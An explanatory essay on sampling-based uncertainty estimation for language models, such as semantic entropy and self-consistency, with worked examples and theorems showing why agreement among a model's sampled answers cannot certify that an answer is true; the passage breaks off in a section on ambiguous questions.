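# Can sampling-based uncertainty certify that a language model's answer is true?

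## How sampled answers become an uncertainty score

Sampling-based uncertainty estimation is a family of methods for deciding how far to trust a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The user or their software asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Wide disagreement counts as a warning. People use these methods because a language model can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and the person asking rarely has a reference answer to compare it with. Asking again takes little effort and doesn't require an expert or a database.

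The best-known method of this kind is semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) extended it to longer answers and to models whose internal probabilities the user cannot see.

### The answer distribution

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding procedure picks one to add to the text. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the main decoding procedures. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same question gets the same answer. Random sampling draws tokens according to their probabilities, so the answer can change between runs. The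 probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

For a fixed question and fixed settings, the probabilities of all the possible answers make up the model's answer distribution. A sample is one answer drawn at random from that distribution. There are far too many possible strings to write the whole distribution out, so the methods use a handful of samples instead.

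One important setting is the temperature, τ. The model first computes a raw score for each token. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard rule, which is to divide every raw score by τ and then convert the results into probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and at τ = 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. Changing τ doesn't change what the model has learned, but its answers will agree more often at a low temperature than at a high one, so the measured spread depends on the settings as well as the model.

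Entropy is the usual measure of spread. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log p, summed over all outcomes. H is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log k, when all k outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so a fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

This formula gives a misleading number when applied directly to a model's answers. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are different strings, so an entropy over strings counts them as three outcomes. A model whose answers all name the same city can then look very uncertain only because the wording varies. Farquhar and colleagues call the entropy over strings naive entropy, and they compute the entropy over meanings instead.

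### Semantic entropy, step by step

Farquhar and colleagues first sample ten answers at temperature 1, with two cut-offs that exclude the least likely tokens. They also sample one answer at temperature 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. They treat this answer as the model's best attempt and try to predict whether it is correct.

The algorithm then clusters the answers by meaning. One sentence entails another if the truth of the first implies the truth of the second. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question. The word "Paris" by itself is not a statement and entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it is equivalent to "The capital of France is Paris." A separate model judges entailment. It can be a general-purpose model such as GPT-3.5, which receives the question and both answers in a prompt, or a smaller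 model trained on natural language inference (NLI), the task of classifying pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. The algorithm compares each new answer with one member of each existing cluster. If entailment holds in both directions, the answer joins that cluster. If it matches no cluster, it starts a new one.

The next step is to give each cluster a probability. The simplest estimate is the cluster's share of the samples, so six answers out of ten give 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues call the entropy calculated from these shares discrete semantic entropy, and it requires only the text of the answers. The alternative is to add up the likelihoods that the model assigned to the answers in each cluster and rescale the sums to total 1. Long answers have tiny likelihoods because they contain many tokens, so likelihoods are usually averaged per token. Farquhar and colleagues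 find that this correction has some empirical success but "little theoretical justification". The two versions performed about equally well in their experiments.

The last step puts the cluster probabilities into the entropy formula. Take the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?". Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on a mutant form of the protein KRAS known as G12C. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that sometimes answers G12C, which is correct, and sometimes G12D, a different mutation. Suppose, for illustration, that ten samples fall into three clusters:

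| Meaning cluster | Samples | p | −p log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Another protein | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. The maximum for ten samples is log 10, or 2.30 nats, reached when all ten answers have different meanings. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides by this maximum to make scores comparable across sample sizes, which here gives 0.39. Weighting the answers by likelihood would change the entropy somewhat. If the average probability per token were 0.9 in each G12C answer, 0.6 in each G12D answer and 0.5 in the remaining one, the cluster probabilities would be 0.70, 0.23 and 0.06, and the entropy would fall to 0.77 nats.

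The 0.90 applies to the question, not to any particular answer, so users see the same score whether they receive the G12C answer or the stray tenth answer. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) therefore distinguish uncertainty, a property of the whole distribution, from confidence, a property of one answer. They found that confidence more reliably indicates whether a given response is correct.

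### Other scores built on agreement

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, observe that the many methods related to semantic entropy share a template. One component compares every pair of answers, and another combines the comparisons into a single number. Most of the innovation has been in the second component.

Lin and colleagues treat the samples as points in a network, where more similar answers have stronger links. Their simplest score counts the clusters. For the question of which city had Zeus as its patron god, "Olympia", "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth" form two clusters. But an answer of "Greece" would only partly match "Olympia", and A can be judged similar to B, and B to C, without A being judged similar to C. So they also define a graded count. They use the table of similarities to compute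 the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that encodes how the points are connected, and add up max(0, 1 − λ) over its eigenvalues λ. When all links are either fully present or absent, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate groups, so the Sotorasib example scores exactly 3. Partial links give values in between.

Counting clusters ignores their sizes. A split of 8, 1 and 1 also scores 3, although its entropy is only 0.64 nats. Other scores in the family use an answer's degree or eccentricity. Degree is the answer's total similarity to the other answers. It can serve as a confidence score for a single answer, since it is high when the answer resembles many others. Eccentricity is the answer's distance from the centre of all the answers when they are placed in a geometric space.

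*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applies the same idea to long texts, on the premise that facts well covered in training will recur across samples while invented ones will vary. In the paper's experiment, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about individuals, and 20 further versions of each. The method compares every sentence of the original passage with each of the 20 versions. Its five variants use text similarity, automatically generated quiz questions, word frequency, an NLI model's judgment of contradiction, or a language model's answer to whether the version supports the sentence. In the last variant, a sentence that 15 of the 20 versions support scores 0.25, on a scale where 1 means no support.

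Human annotators found that 73% of the 1,908 sentences were at least partly false. The best variant detected these with an area under the precision–recall curve of 93.4, compared with 87.5 for the best score based on GPT-3's own token probabilities and 73.0 for random guessing. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation between the passage scores and the human ratings rose from 78 to 86 on a scale of 100.

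### When the clustering goes wrong

A score based on meanings depends on judging correctly which answers mean the same. Farquhar and colleagues give an example where their own method fails. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B answered "1 October 1998", which agrees with the reference answer of 1998. They print three more samples, of which two gave the full date and one gave only the year. The year does not entail the date, so the algorithm made two clusters and flagged a correct answer as unreliable. The entropy of those three samples alone would be 0.64 nats, whereas it would be zero if they were all in one cluster.

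The system can also make the opposite mistake and merge answers that differ in meaning, which lowers the entropy and hides a real disagreement. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, the Oxford research group behind the study, gives an example. For a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames, the system merged "brain" with "central nervous system", although only "brain" is right.

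How common such mistakes are depends on the comparison model. Hoche and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." NLI models rated their similarity at only 0.29 on average. General-purpose sentence encoders, which turn sentences into lists of numbers and compare the lists, made the opposite mistake. They gave pairs with different key facts an average similarity of 0.91 because the rest of the wording was the same. *Anchor and Check* (2026) reports a separate test with a small NLI model, in which 8% of 200 audited merges were clearly wrong.

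### Why few samples give too low a value

Estimating entropy from only ten samples also tends to give too low a value, because the samples can miss less common answers. A meaning with a probability of 0.1 fails to appear in ten draws 35% of the time, and the estimate then omits its contribution to the entropy. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, its true entropy is 0.50 nats. But in about 11% of runs, all ten samples will give the more common answer, and the estimate will be zero.

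The cluster shares in a sample are right on average, but the entropy computed from them is too low on average because entropy is a concave function of the probabilities. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) traces most of the shortfall to outcomes that never appear in the sample. *SENECA* (2026) notes that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general, so no formula removes the problem entirely.

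McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this bias in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They compared the discrete estimate from ten samples with the entropy from 100 samples, which stood in for the true value. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the mean squared error was between 1.64 and 2.04 for the five models they tested, or a typical error of about 1.3 to 1.4 in units of entropy. On HotpotQA, where each question came with supporting text, the mean squared error was between 0.09 and 0.68. The bias therefore does not shift all questions by the same amount, and it can change how they rank by uncertainty.

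McCabe and colleagues borrow a solution from ecologists, who face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. When more clusters contain only one sample, more meanings have probably been missed. In the Sotorasib example, one of the ten samples is alone in its cluster, so the estimated coverage is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The Chao–Shen estimator, a standard correction from ecology, then raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.06 nats. McCabe and colleagues' own variant cut the mean squared error on BioASQ to between 0.69 and 0.83.

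An alternative is to draw more samples, but this costs more because each answer requires a run of the model, and the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. OATML estimates that semantic entropy costs roughly ten times as much as a single answer. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) reduces this cost with a Bayesian estimate that draws more samples only for questions where the entropy is still unclear. Their method matched the error detection of Farquhar and colleagues with 59% of the samples.

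Even with unlimited samples and perfect clustering, the procedure would only give the exact entropy of the model's distribution over meanings. Experiments would still be needed to find out how that entropy relates to whether the answer is true.

### How well the score ranks answers

Researchers usually test these scores with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every wrong answer as more uncertain than every correct one gives 1.

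Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google queries and school mathematics. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set had 400 test questions. Some questions came with background passages, which the researchers withheld because the models made too few mistakes with them to study. GPT-4 graded each answer against the reference, and the researchers checked its grading against human judgment. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for naive entropy. Asking the model to rate its own answer after seeing its alternatives scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on labelled answers scored 0.687. Comparing meanings instead of strings clearly improved the ranking, but in about one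 in five pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, semantic entropy still rated the correct one as more uncertain.

Later results vary much more. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, a 2026 study of newer small models, reports an AUROC of 0.884 for Llama 3.2 3B on trivia but 0.648 for Qwen3 4B on medical questions. Hoche and colleagues found a mean of 0.610 over 18 combinations of models and datasets, half of them with questions about images. When they kept the same entropy formula but replaced the NLI model with an encoder trained to recognise whether two answers state the same fact, the mean rose to 0.726, and on trivia it rose from 0.577 to 0.840. The comparison step may also explain part of the gap between 0.610 and the 0.790 in *Nature*, since Farquhar and colleagues used the more capable GPT-3.5 for it, though the models and questions also differ.

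AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change it. Even a high AUROC therefore doesn't show what share of answers with an entropy of 0.90 nats are wrong. Estimating that share requires a calibrated score, meaning that among answers given with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Lamb and colleagues stress that neither good ranking nor good calibration implies the other. They found that the fixed temperatures common in this research produce systematically miscalibrated confidence in meanings, and that tuning the temperature on a separate set of questions with known answers improves both ranking and calibration.

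Farquhar and colleagues ran a smaller test on longer texts. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and split the text into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. Regenerating a sentence could change its topic from the person's career to their family, so the researchers had a language model write, for each claim, six questions it could answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, then averaged it over the six questions. This score separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. The test shows that the approach can work on longer text, but with 45 false claims from a single model, it gives only a rough idea of how well.

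### What the score leaves open

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, changing with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They distinguish these from errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them, systematic failures of reasoning, and deception in pursuit of a reward. They write that the method "does not guarantee factuality". In the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

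The authors describe their results as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because the tests also counted other kinds of errors. That is a fair way to assess the method, but a user faces all of these errors and does not know in advance which kind an answer contains.

Such a score can mislead as evidence of truth in two ways. First, correct answers can differ. Lin and colleagues give the example of when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl. In 2023 this question had two defensible answers: 2018, the year of the game, and 2017, the season it belonged to. A model that alternates between them has high entropy but makes no mistake. Second, a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and this confident error has an entropy of zero. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an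 AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The scores measure consistency (whether a model's answers agree with each other), while the user wants correctness (whether an answer agrees with the facts). *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, calls confusing the two a "category error".

Certifying an answer requires more than a good ranking. It requires either establishing that the answer is true or putting a numerical limit on the chance of error under stated assumptions. For example, the limit might be that at most 5% of answers with an entropy below 0.3 nats are wrong, provided that new questions resemble those used to measure the error rate. The 5% cannot come from H = −Σ p log p, because the formula's only input is the probability of each cluster. The entropy of ten samples is zero whether they all name G12C or all name G12D.

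## Why a model's own answers do not settle what is true

The Sotorasib example is one case of a general argument. Every score described so far is computed from answers drawn from the answer distribution p, so it has the form s = f(p). Whether an answer is correct also depends on the facts. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Srey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) represents the facts by a truth function g*, which takes a question x and an answer y and returns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Because f does not depend on g*, a change in g* that left p the same could make a true answer false without changing the score.

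After a model's training ends, the truth can change while its answers stay the same. Suppose a town gets a new mayor a month after training ends. Someone asks the model who the mayor is on the day before the handover and again on the day after, and all ten samples name the old mayor both times. The entropy is zero on both days, but the answer is true only on the first. A rule such as "accept the answer if the entropy is below 0.3 nats" gives the same result on both days, so it must be wrong on one of them. Random sampling doesn't solve this problem, because any given set of ten answers is equally likely on either day.

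The argument also applies to scores based on token probabilities and to asking the model to rate its own answer. Both methods depend only on the model and the question, which have not changed.

The problem also arises with facts that don't change over time. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) gives the example of a question about the title of Michael Jackson's 1988 autobiography. A model may answer confidently because it memorised the title, or because it memorised a distorted version of it. The paper concludes that uncertainty and correctness are "largely independent" for such questions. That claim is stronger than the argument above, which only rules out a logical link. Much of the text that models learn from is accurate, so an answer that dominates p may well be true more often than one that doesn't. How much more often depends on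 the model and the questions, so it can't be worked out from the formula for the score.

### More samples give a better estimate of p

Repeated sampling can limit how often a model would answer differently, but it can't show that the repeated answer is true. If the model gives some other answer with probability q, the chance that ten samples all miss it is (1 − q)¹⁰, which equals 5% when q is 0.26. So ten identical answers show, with 95% confidence, that the model gives other answers at most 26% of the time. A hundred identical answers reduce this limit to 3%, and a thousand to 0.3%. These limits would be the same if the repeated answer were false.

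In *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025) separate the two sources of error. They analyse self-consistency, a method that samples several chains of reasoning and picks the most common final answer. The method uses an answer's share of n samples as its confidence in that answer. Let p be the true probability of the answer under the model, and let C be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The expected squared gap between the sampled share and C is then

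p(1 − p)/n + (p − C)².

Zhou and colleagues call the first term the estimation error and the second the model error. Only the estimation error depends on n, the number of samples. For a wrong answer with p = 0.9, the model error is 0.81 however many samples are drawn, while the estimation error is 0.009 for ten samples and 0.0009 for a hundred. Ten times the computation therefore reduces the total only from 0.819 to 0.811. If the same answer were right, the model error would be 0.01. The user cannot tell which case applies, because p is 0.9 in both.

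### Why repeated samples are not independent witnesses

In everyday life, agreement is often good evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes C. I. Lewis's argument about unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each witness may deserve little trust, but there are many possible false stories, so they would be very unlikely to all choose the same one by chance. The best explanation of their agreement is that the story is true.

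The modern version of the argument depends on two conditions. First, the reports must be conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the story is true, hearing one witness tell it doesn't change the chance that another will. Second, each report must have some credibility of its own. Olsson proved in 2002 that if a single report doesn't change the probability that the story is true, no number of conditionally independent reports will change it either.

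Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each witness independently reports correctly 70% of the time. One witness who supports the claim raises its probability to 70%, two raise it to 84%, and ten raise it above 99.9%. Now suppose a model always answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the other 30% incorrectly. Its answer to a question has a 70% chance of being right, and sampling ten answers leaves that chance at 70% because all ten are the same.

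The 26% figure is based on samples being independent of each other given p. Unlike the witnesses' reports, however, samples are not independent given the facts. If a claim is false and one witness has supported it, the next witness has a 30% chance of making the same mistake, whereas a model that has supported a false claim once will do so every time.

Lewis's argument also depends on false stories varying widely, but a model's wrong answers can be much less varied. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found in all ten comparisons that switching on a model's reasoning mode, without changing its weights, made two wrong answers more likely to match.

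Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a similar mistake in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines a man who is unsure he has remembered a train's departure time correctly, so he checks by recalling a page of the timetable. Wittgenstein objects that justification "consists in appealing to something independent", and that the remembered page cannot confirm the first memory unless it can itself be tested for correctness. He compares the man's check to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

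The newspaper comparison fits a model that gives the same answer ten times, because the agreement does not prove that the answer is right. It fits less well when the answers differ, since copies of a newspaper are normally identical. If two copies did give different departure times for the same train, the reader would know that at least one was wrong without calling the station. Disagreement among a model's answers likewise proves that some of them are wrong. The ten Sotorasib answers fall into three clusters, only one of which can be correct, and the largest contains six answers, so at most six of the ten can be right.

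### Why the scores work for questions with one right answer

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems that make this asymmetry precise. The theorems compare the model's distribution over meanings, p, with a true distribution, p*, which gives the probability of each correct answer. For "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?", p* puts all its probability on insulin. For a question about which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, p* is spread over several drugs.

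They define the model's total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two distributions, which is the sum of two parts:

total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

The first part is aleatoric uncertainty, the spread that belongs to the question. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from p* and is zero when they are the same. If a question has only one right answer, H(p*) is zero and the epistemic uncertainty is −log p(right answer). It is 0.11 nats if the model gives the right answer with probability 0.9, and 2.30 nats if that probability is 0.1.

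The theorem about high entropy (Theorem 3.1) follows from the fact that a spread-out distribution cannot put much probability on any single answer. Let δ be the lowest entropy that counts as high, K the number of possible answers, and α the largest probability that one answer can have when the entropy is at least δ. The value of α is the solution of

−α log α − (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(K − 1)) = δ.

The right answer cannot have a probability above α, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least −log α. With two possible answers and an entropy of 0.5 nats, α is about 0.80. With ten possible answers and the same entropy, α is about 0.91, because a probability of 0.09 split evenly among nine alternatives adds about as much entropy as 0.20 on a single alternative.

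This result needs no labelled data, only a question with one right answer and correct clustering. In the two-answer case, it means that a randomly drawn answer is wrong at least 20% of the time. Even when high entropy guarantees a certain rate of error among the samples, the most common answer can still be right. A model that gives the right answer 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time has an entropy of 0.5 nats, yet a user who takes the majority answer will nearly always be right.

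Low entropy does not come with a similar guarantee. When the entropy is low, most of the probability lies on one answer. If that answer is right, the epistemic uncertainty is small, and if it is wrong, the epistemic uncertainty is large. Theorem 3.2 limits how often the second case can occur. It uses the model's average loss L, which is the average of −log p(right answer) over all the questions. Let γ be the smallest probability that the top answer can have when the entropy is at most δ. Then

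Pr(the right answer has probability at least γ, given entropy at most δ) ≥ 1 − L / [−log(1 − γ) × Pr(entropy at most δ)].

Suppose γ is 0.9, which corresponds to an entropy threshold of 0.33 nats. Suppose also that the average loss is 0.5 nats and that 70% of the questions have an entropy below the threshold. The bound follows in three steps:

1. If the model puts at least 0.9 on a wrong answer, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.1. Each such question contributes at least −log 0.1 = 2.30 nats of loss.
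2. The average loss over all questions is only 0.5 nats, so at most 0.5/2.30, or 22%, of all questions can be of this kind.
3. Even if all of these are among the 70% with low entropy, they make up at most 31% of that group. For at least 69% of the low-entropy questions, the model therefore puts at least 0.9 on the right answer.

The guarantee is very sensitive to the average loss. With the other two numbers unchanged, a loss of 0.1 nats raises it to 94%, and a loss of 1 nat lowers it to 38%. Above 1.61 nats, the bound is negative and gives no information. Limiting the share of confident errors to 5% would require a loss of about 0.08 nats or less.

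Calculating the loss requires the probability the model assigns to the right answer, so someone must know the right answer. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the argument about the mayor. When the town changes mayors, the model's entropy stays the same but its loss on that question rises. If enough facts change, the guarantee no longer holds, and only someone with up-to-date answers would find out. The low training loss that a developer reports isn't a substitute, because it is an average over tokens of training text, and the theorem needs the average over the questions users ask.

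The loss is also difficult to measure for the errors that matter most. If the right answer never appears among the samples, its estimated probability is zero and the loss is infinite. Tomov and colleagues replace such zeros with 0.01, which limits the loss on any one question to about 4.6 nats. This is a reasonable way to keep the loss finite, but the measured loss will be too low if the model gives the right answer far less often than once in a hundred attempts.

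Their experiments fit the theorems. They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with one right answer each, from six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They calculated how often semantic entropy correctly ranked two questions by epistemic uncertainty. The results ranged from 0.73 to 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing. In a separate comparison within the Gemma 3 family, the figure rose from 0.78 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.93 for the 27-billion-parameter one. We would expect this rise from the second theorem if the larger models have a lower loss on trivia. Neither theorem holds for questions with several right answers, and Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of p can separate a lack of knowledge from ambiguity in that case.

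### How much a score can reveal about correctness

Srey and colleagues approach the same problem through information theory. The mutual information I(C, S) measures how much a score S reveals about whether an answer is correct, C. They prove that

|AUROC − 0.5| ≤ √( I(C, S) / (2c(1 − c)) ),

where c is the share of answers that are correct. If half the answers are correct and the score carries 0.02 nats of information about correctness, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.70. With 0.005 nats, it cannot exceed 0.60.

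They also prove that this information can be arbitrarily close to zero for predictive entropy, which is calculated from the model's token probabilities. Their proof constructs a model that chooses between a right and a wrong answer. The two answers differ at one key point, such as a name, and the rest is routine wording with the same pattern of probabilities, so the entropy is the same for both. This shows only that such a model is possible, and a real one could be much better.

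Srey and colleagues tested semantic entropy on three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. The AUROC ranged from 0.37 to 0.61. In six of the nine combinations it was below 0.5, meaning that correct answers tended to have higher entropy than wrong ones. These results are much worse than Farquhar and colleagues' average of 0.790, though differences in sampling or clustering may account for part of the gap. Without labelled answers, a user cannot tell whether semantic entropy's AUROC on their own model and questions would be closer to 0.79 or 0.37.

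### The claim that these methods are just clustering

The ICML paper *Position* argues that mainstream uncertainty estimation for language models is unsupervised clustering, and that this is why consistency gets confused with correctness. An unsupervised clustering algorithm sorts data into groups by similarity, without information about what the right groups are. Statisticians can measure how compact and well separated the groups are, but these measures cannot show whether the groups correspond to anything real.

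The description fits both semantic entropy and the network-based scores of Lin and colleagues. The eigenvalues they use are standard in spectral clustering, which finds groups of closely connected points in a network.

The argument is weaker for P(True), a method that asks the model whether a proposed answer is true and measures the probability it gives to the word "True". *Position* argues that P(True) tests whether an answer falls within a region of high confidence inside the model, even though it does not compare several answers with each other. The paper's evidence is a plot of Qwen2.5-32B's internal states during this test, in which states with high and low P(True) form separate groups. But the model computes P(True) from those states, so it is unsurprising that they differ. The plot doesn't show whether the model used relevant knowledge to reach its verdict.

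*Position* also reports that different methods disagree about which questions are uncertain. For QASC, a set of school science questions, it compares lists of the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. It uses Jaccard similarity, the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The similarity was 0.134 for semantic entropy and the eigenvalue score, which means that the two lists had about 24% of their questions in common. For semantic entropy and P(True), it was 0.080, or about 15% in common. Two random lists would share about 10%.

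This result comes from one model and one set of questions, but it is a problem for anyone who treats these scores as interchangeable measures of a single quantity, uncertainty. It also fits poorly with the paper's statement that the methods are "philosophically identical". The methods get their information from the same source but can use it in very different ways.

The paper exempts some methods from its criticism, including classifiers trained on labelled answers and scores based directly on token probabilities. The token-based scores avoid the problems of clustering, but they too would stay the same when the town changed mayors, because they use no information from outside the model. That lack of outside information is a more basic limitation than clustering.

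Farquhar and colleagues present it as an advantage that semantic entropy is unsupervised, because a method that learns from labelled examples assumes that future questions will resemble those examples. In their tests, a trained classifier performed worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because computing it requires no labels, although turning an entropy into a chance of error still does.

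### Should uncertainty describe belief or truth?

*Position* discusses an objection from the Bayesian view, which treats probability as a degree of belief. On this view, an uncertainty score should reflect what the model believes. If biased training data led the model to a firm but false belief, a good score should show high confidence, and the fault lies with the model.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) apply a version of this view in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. They observe that models often sound certain even when asking the same question repeatedly produces different answers. Their method samples ten answers to each question and measures how often the other samples contradict each one. It then adds a phrase expressing the corresponding level of confidence to the answer and trains the model on the results. For example, an answer with a confidence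 between 0.55 and 0.70 is marked "likely", and one above 0.90 is marked "certain".

The training requires no reference answers, because Eikema and colleagues leave correctness to the model's original training. They score the match between wording and confidence on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no relationship. On questions about lesser-known people and things, the best version of the method raised this score from 0.52 or 0.53 to between 0.71 and 0.79 for three models. In tests of one model on three sets of questions, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls this kind of match "faithful calibration" to distinguish it from the usual kind, which compares confidence with factual accuracy.

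This method would be an improvement in the Sotorasib example. The model would attach "likely" to G12C and "unlikely" to G12D, so a user who received the wrong answer would have a reason to check it. But if all ten samples named G12D, the method would train the model to write that the target is certainly G12D, which would be false even though "certainly" matches p.

*Position* answers the Bayesian objection by arguing that a score that shows high confidence in a false answer is useless as a safeguard, however accurately it describes the model. It adds that researchers already judge these scores by how well they separate correct answers from wrong ones, so when the scores fail at this, researchers cannot defend them by saying they only measure the model's belief.

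Those who say the formula measures a model's belief are right. Zero is the correct entropy for a model that always names G12D, and a better estimator would give the same value. To remove errors that a model repeats consistently, researchers have to change the model or bring in other evidence. *Position* is also right about what users need and about the standard the field has set itself. A doctor who reads "it is certain that the target is G12D" will think the sentence describes the protein. If it only describes how often the model repeats itself, the doctor needs to be told so.

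Calling the sampling probabilities the model's "belief" is also a problem because they depend on the temperature. If a lower temperature raises an answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.94, as in the earlier example, the answer moves from "quite likely" to "certain" on the scale that Eikema and colleagues use. They avoid this by sampling from the model's unadjusted distribution. This makes the method consistent, but they are still choosing which of several distributions to call the model's belief.

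## Correct answers that differ in meaning

The ten Sotorasib answers had to include some errors because only one of the three clusters could be right. Many other questions have several correct answers that differ in meaning. For example, the fire triangle is a standard diagram showing that a fire needs heat, fuel and oxygen. A model asked to name one component can correctly give any of the three.

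Tomov and colleagues use this question in their tests. They estimated from Wikipedia how often writers mention each component in connection with the fire triangle, and got shares of 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. A model that gave the three answers with exactly these probabilities would have a semantic entropy of

0.35 × 1.05 + 0.36 × 1.02 + 0.29 × 1.24 = 1.09 nats,

where the second number in each product is −log p. This is almost the maximum for three answers, which is log 3, or 1.10 nats. The Sotorasib model had an entropy of only 0.90 nats, although at least four of its ten answers were wrong. A rule that rejects answers with an entropy above 1 nat would therefore reject the model that is always right and accept the one that is often wrong.

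Better clustering would not help when correct answers differ in meaning, as heat, fuel and oxygen do. This is different from separating "1998" from "1 October 1998", which is a mistake by the comparison model.

### Several right answers or an unclear question

The fire-triangle question is clear and has three right answers. Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024), in *MAQA*, give the similar example of asking what the renewable energy sources are, which has more than one right answer however clearly it is worded. An underspecified question leaves out something that would settle which answer the asker wants. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) describes questions that lack a necessary part, use a word or name that can refer to more than one thing, or have answers that depend on the perspective or level of detail the asker has in mind. The question in the title, for instance, doesn't specify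 which championship.

When a question has several right answers, the model can give any of them. But an answer to an underspecified question may be true under one reading and useless to a person who meant another, so the model should ask for clarification or state which reading it has chosen.

It isn't always clear whether a question is ambiguous or has several correct answers. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, quote a question about the most common type of rock in Earth's crust. The reference answers are granite, which is the most common in the continents, and mafic rocks, which dominate under the oceans. Some people would accept either answer, while others would want to specify which part of the crust they meant.

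Questions with more than one correct answer are common. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite a finding that over half of the real search queries behind AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, have more than one plausible answer. They put the share of ambiguous questions at about 16% in TriviaQA, a dataset that researchers usually treat as having one right answer per question. A user would therefore have to know whether their question is ambiguous before relying on the guarantee that comes with high entropy.

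### Why the answer distribution cannot reveal the cause of the spread

The cross-entropy between the reference distribution p* and the model's distribution p is −Σ p* log p, summed over all answers. Since log p = log p* − log(p*/p), it splits into the two terms from the previous section:

−Σ p* log p = −Σ p* log p* + Σ p* log(p*/p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

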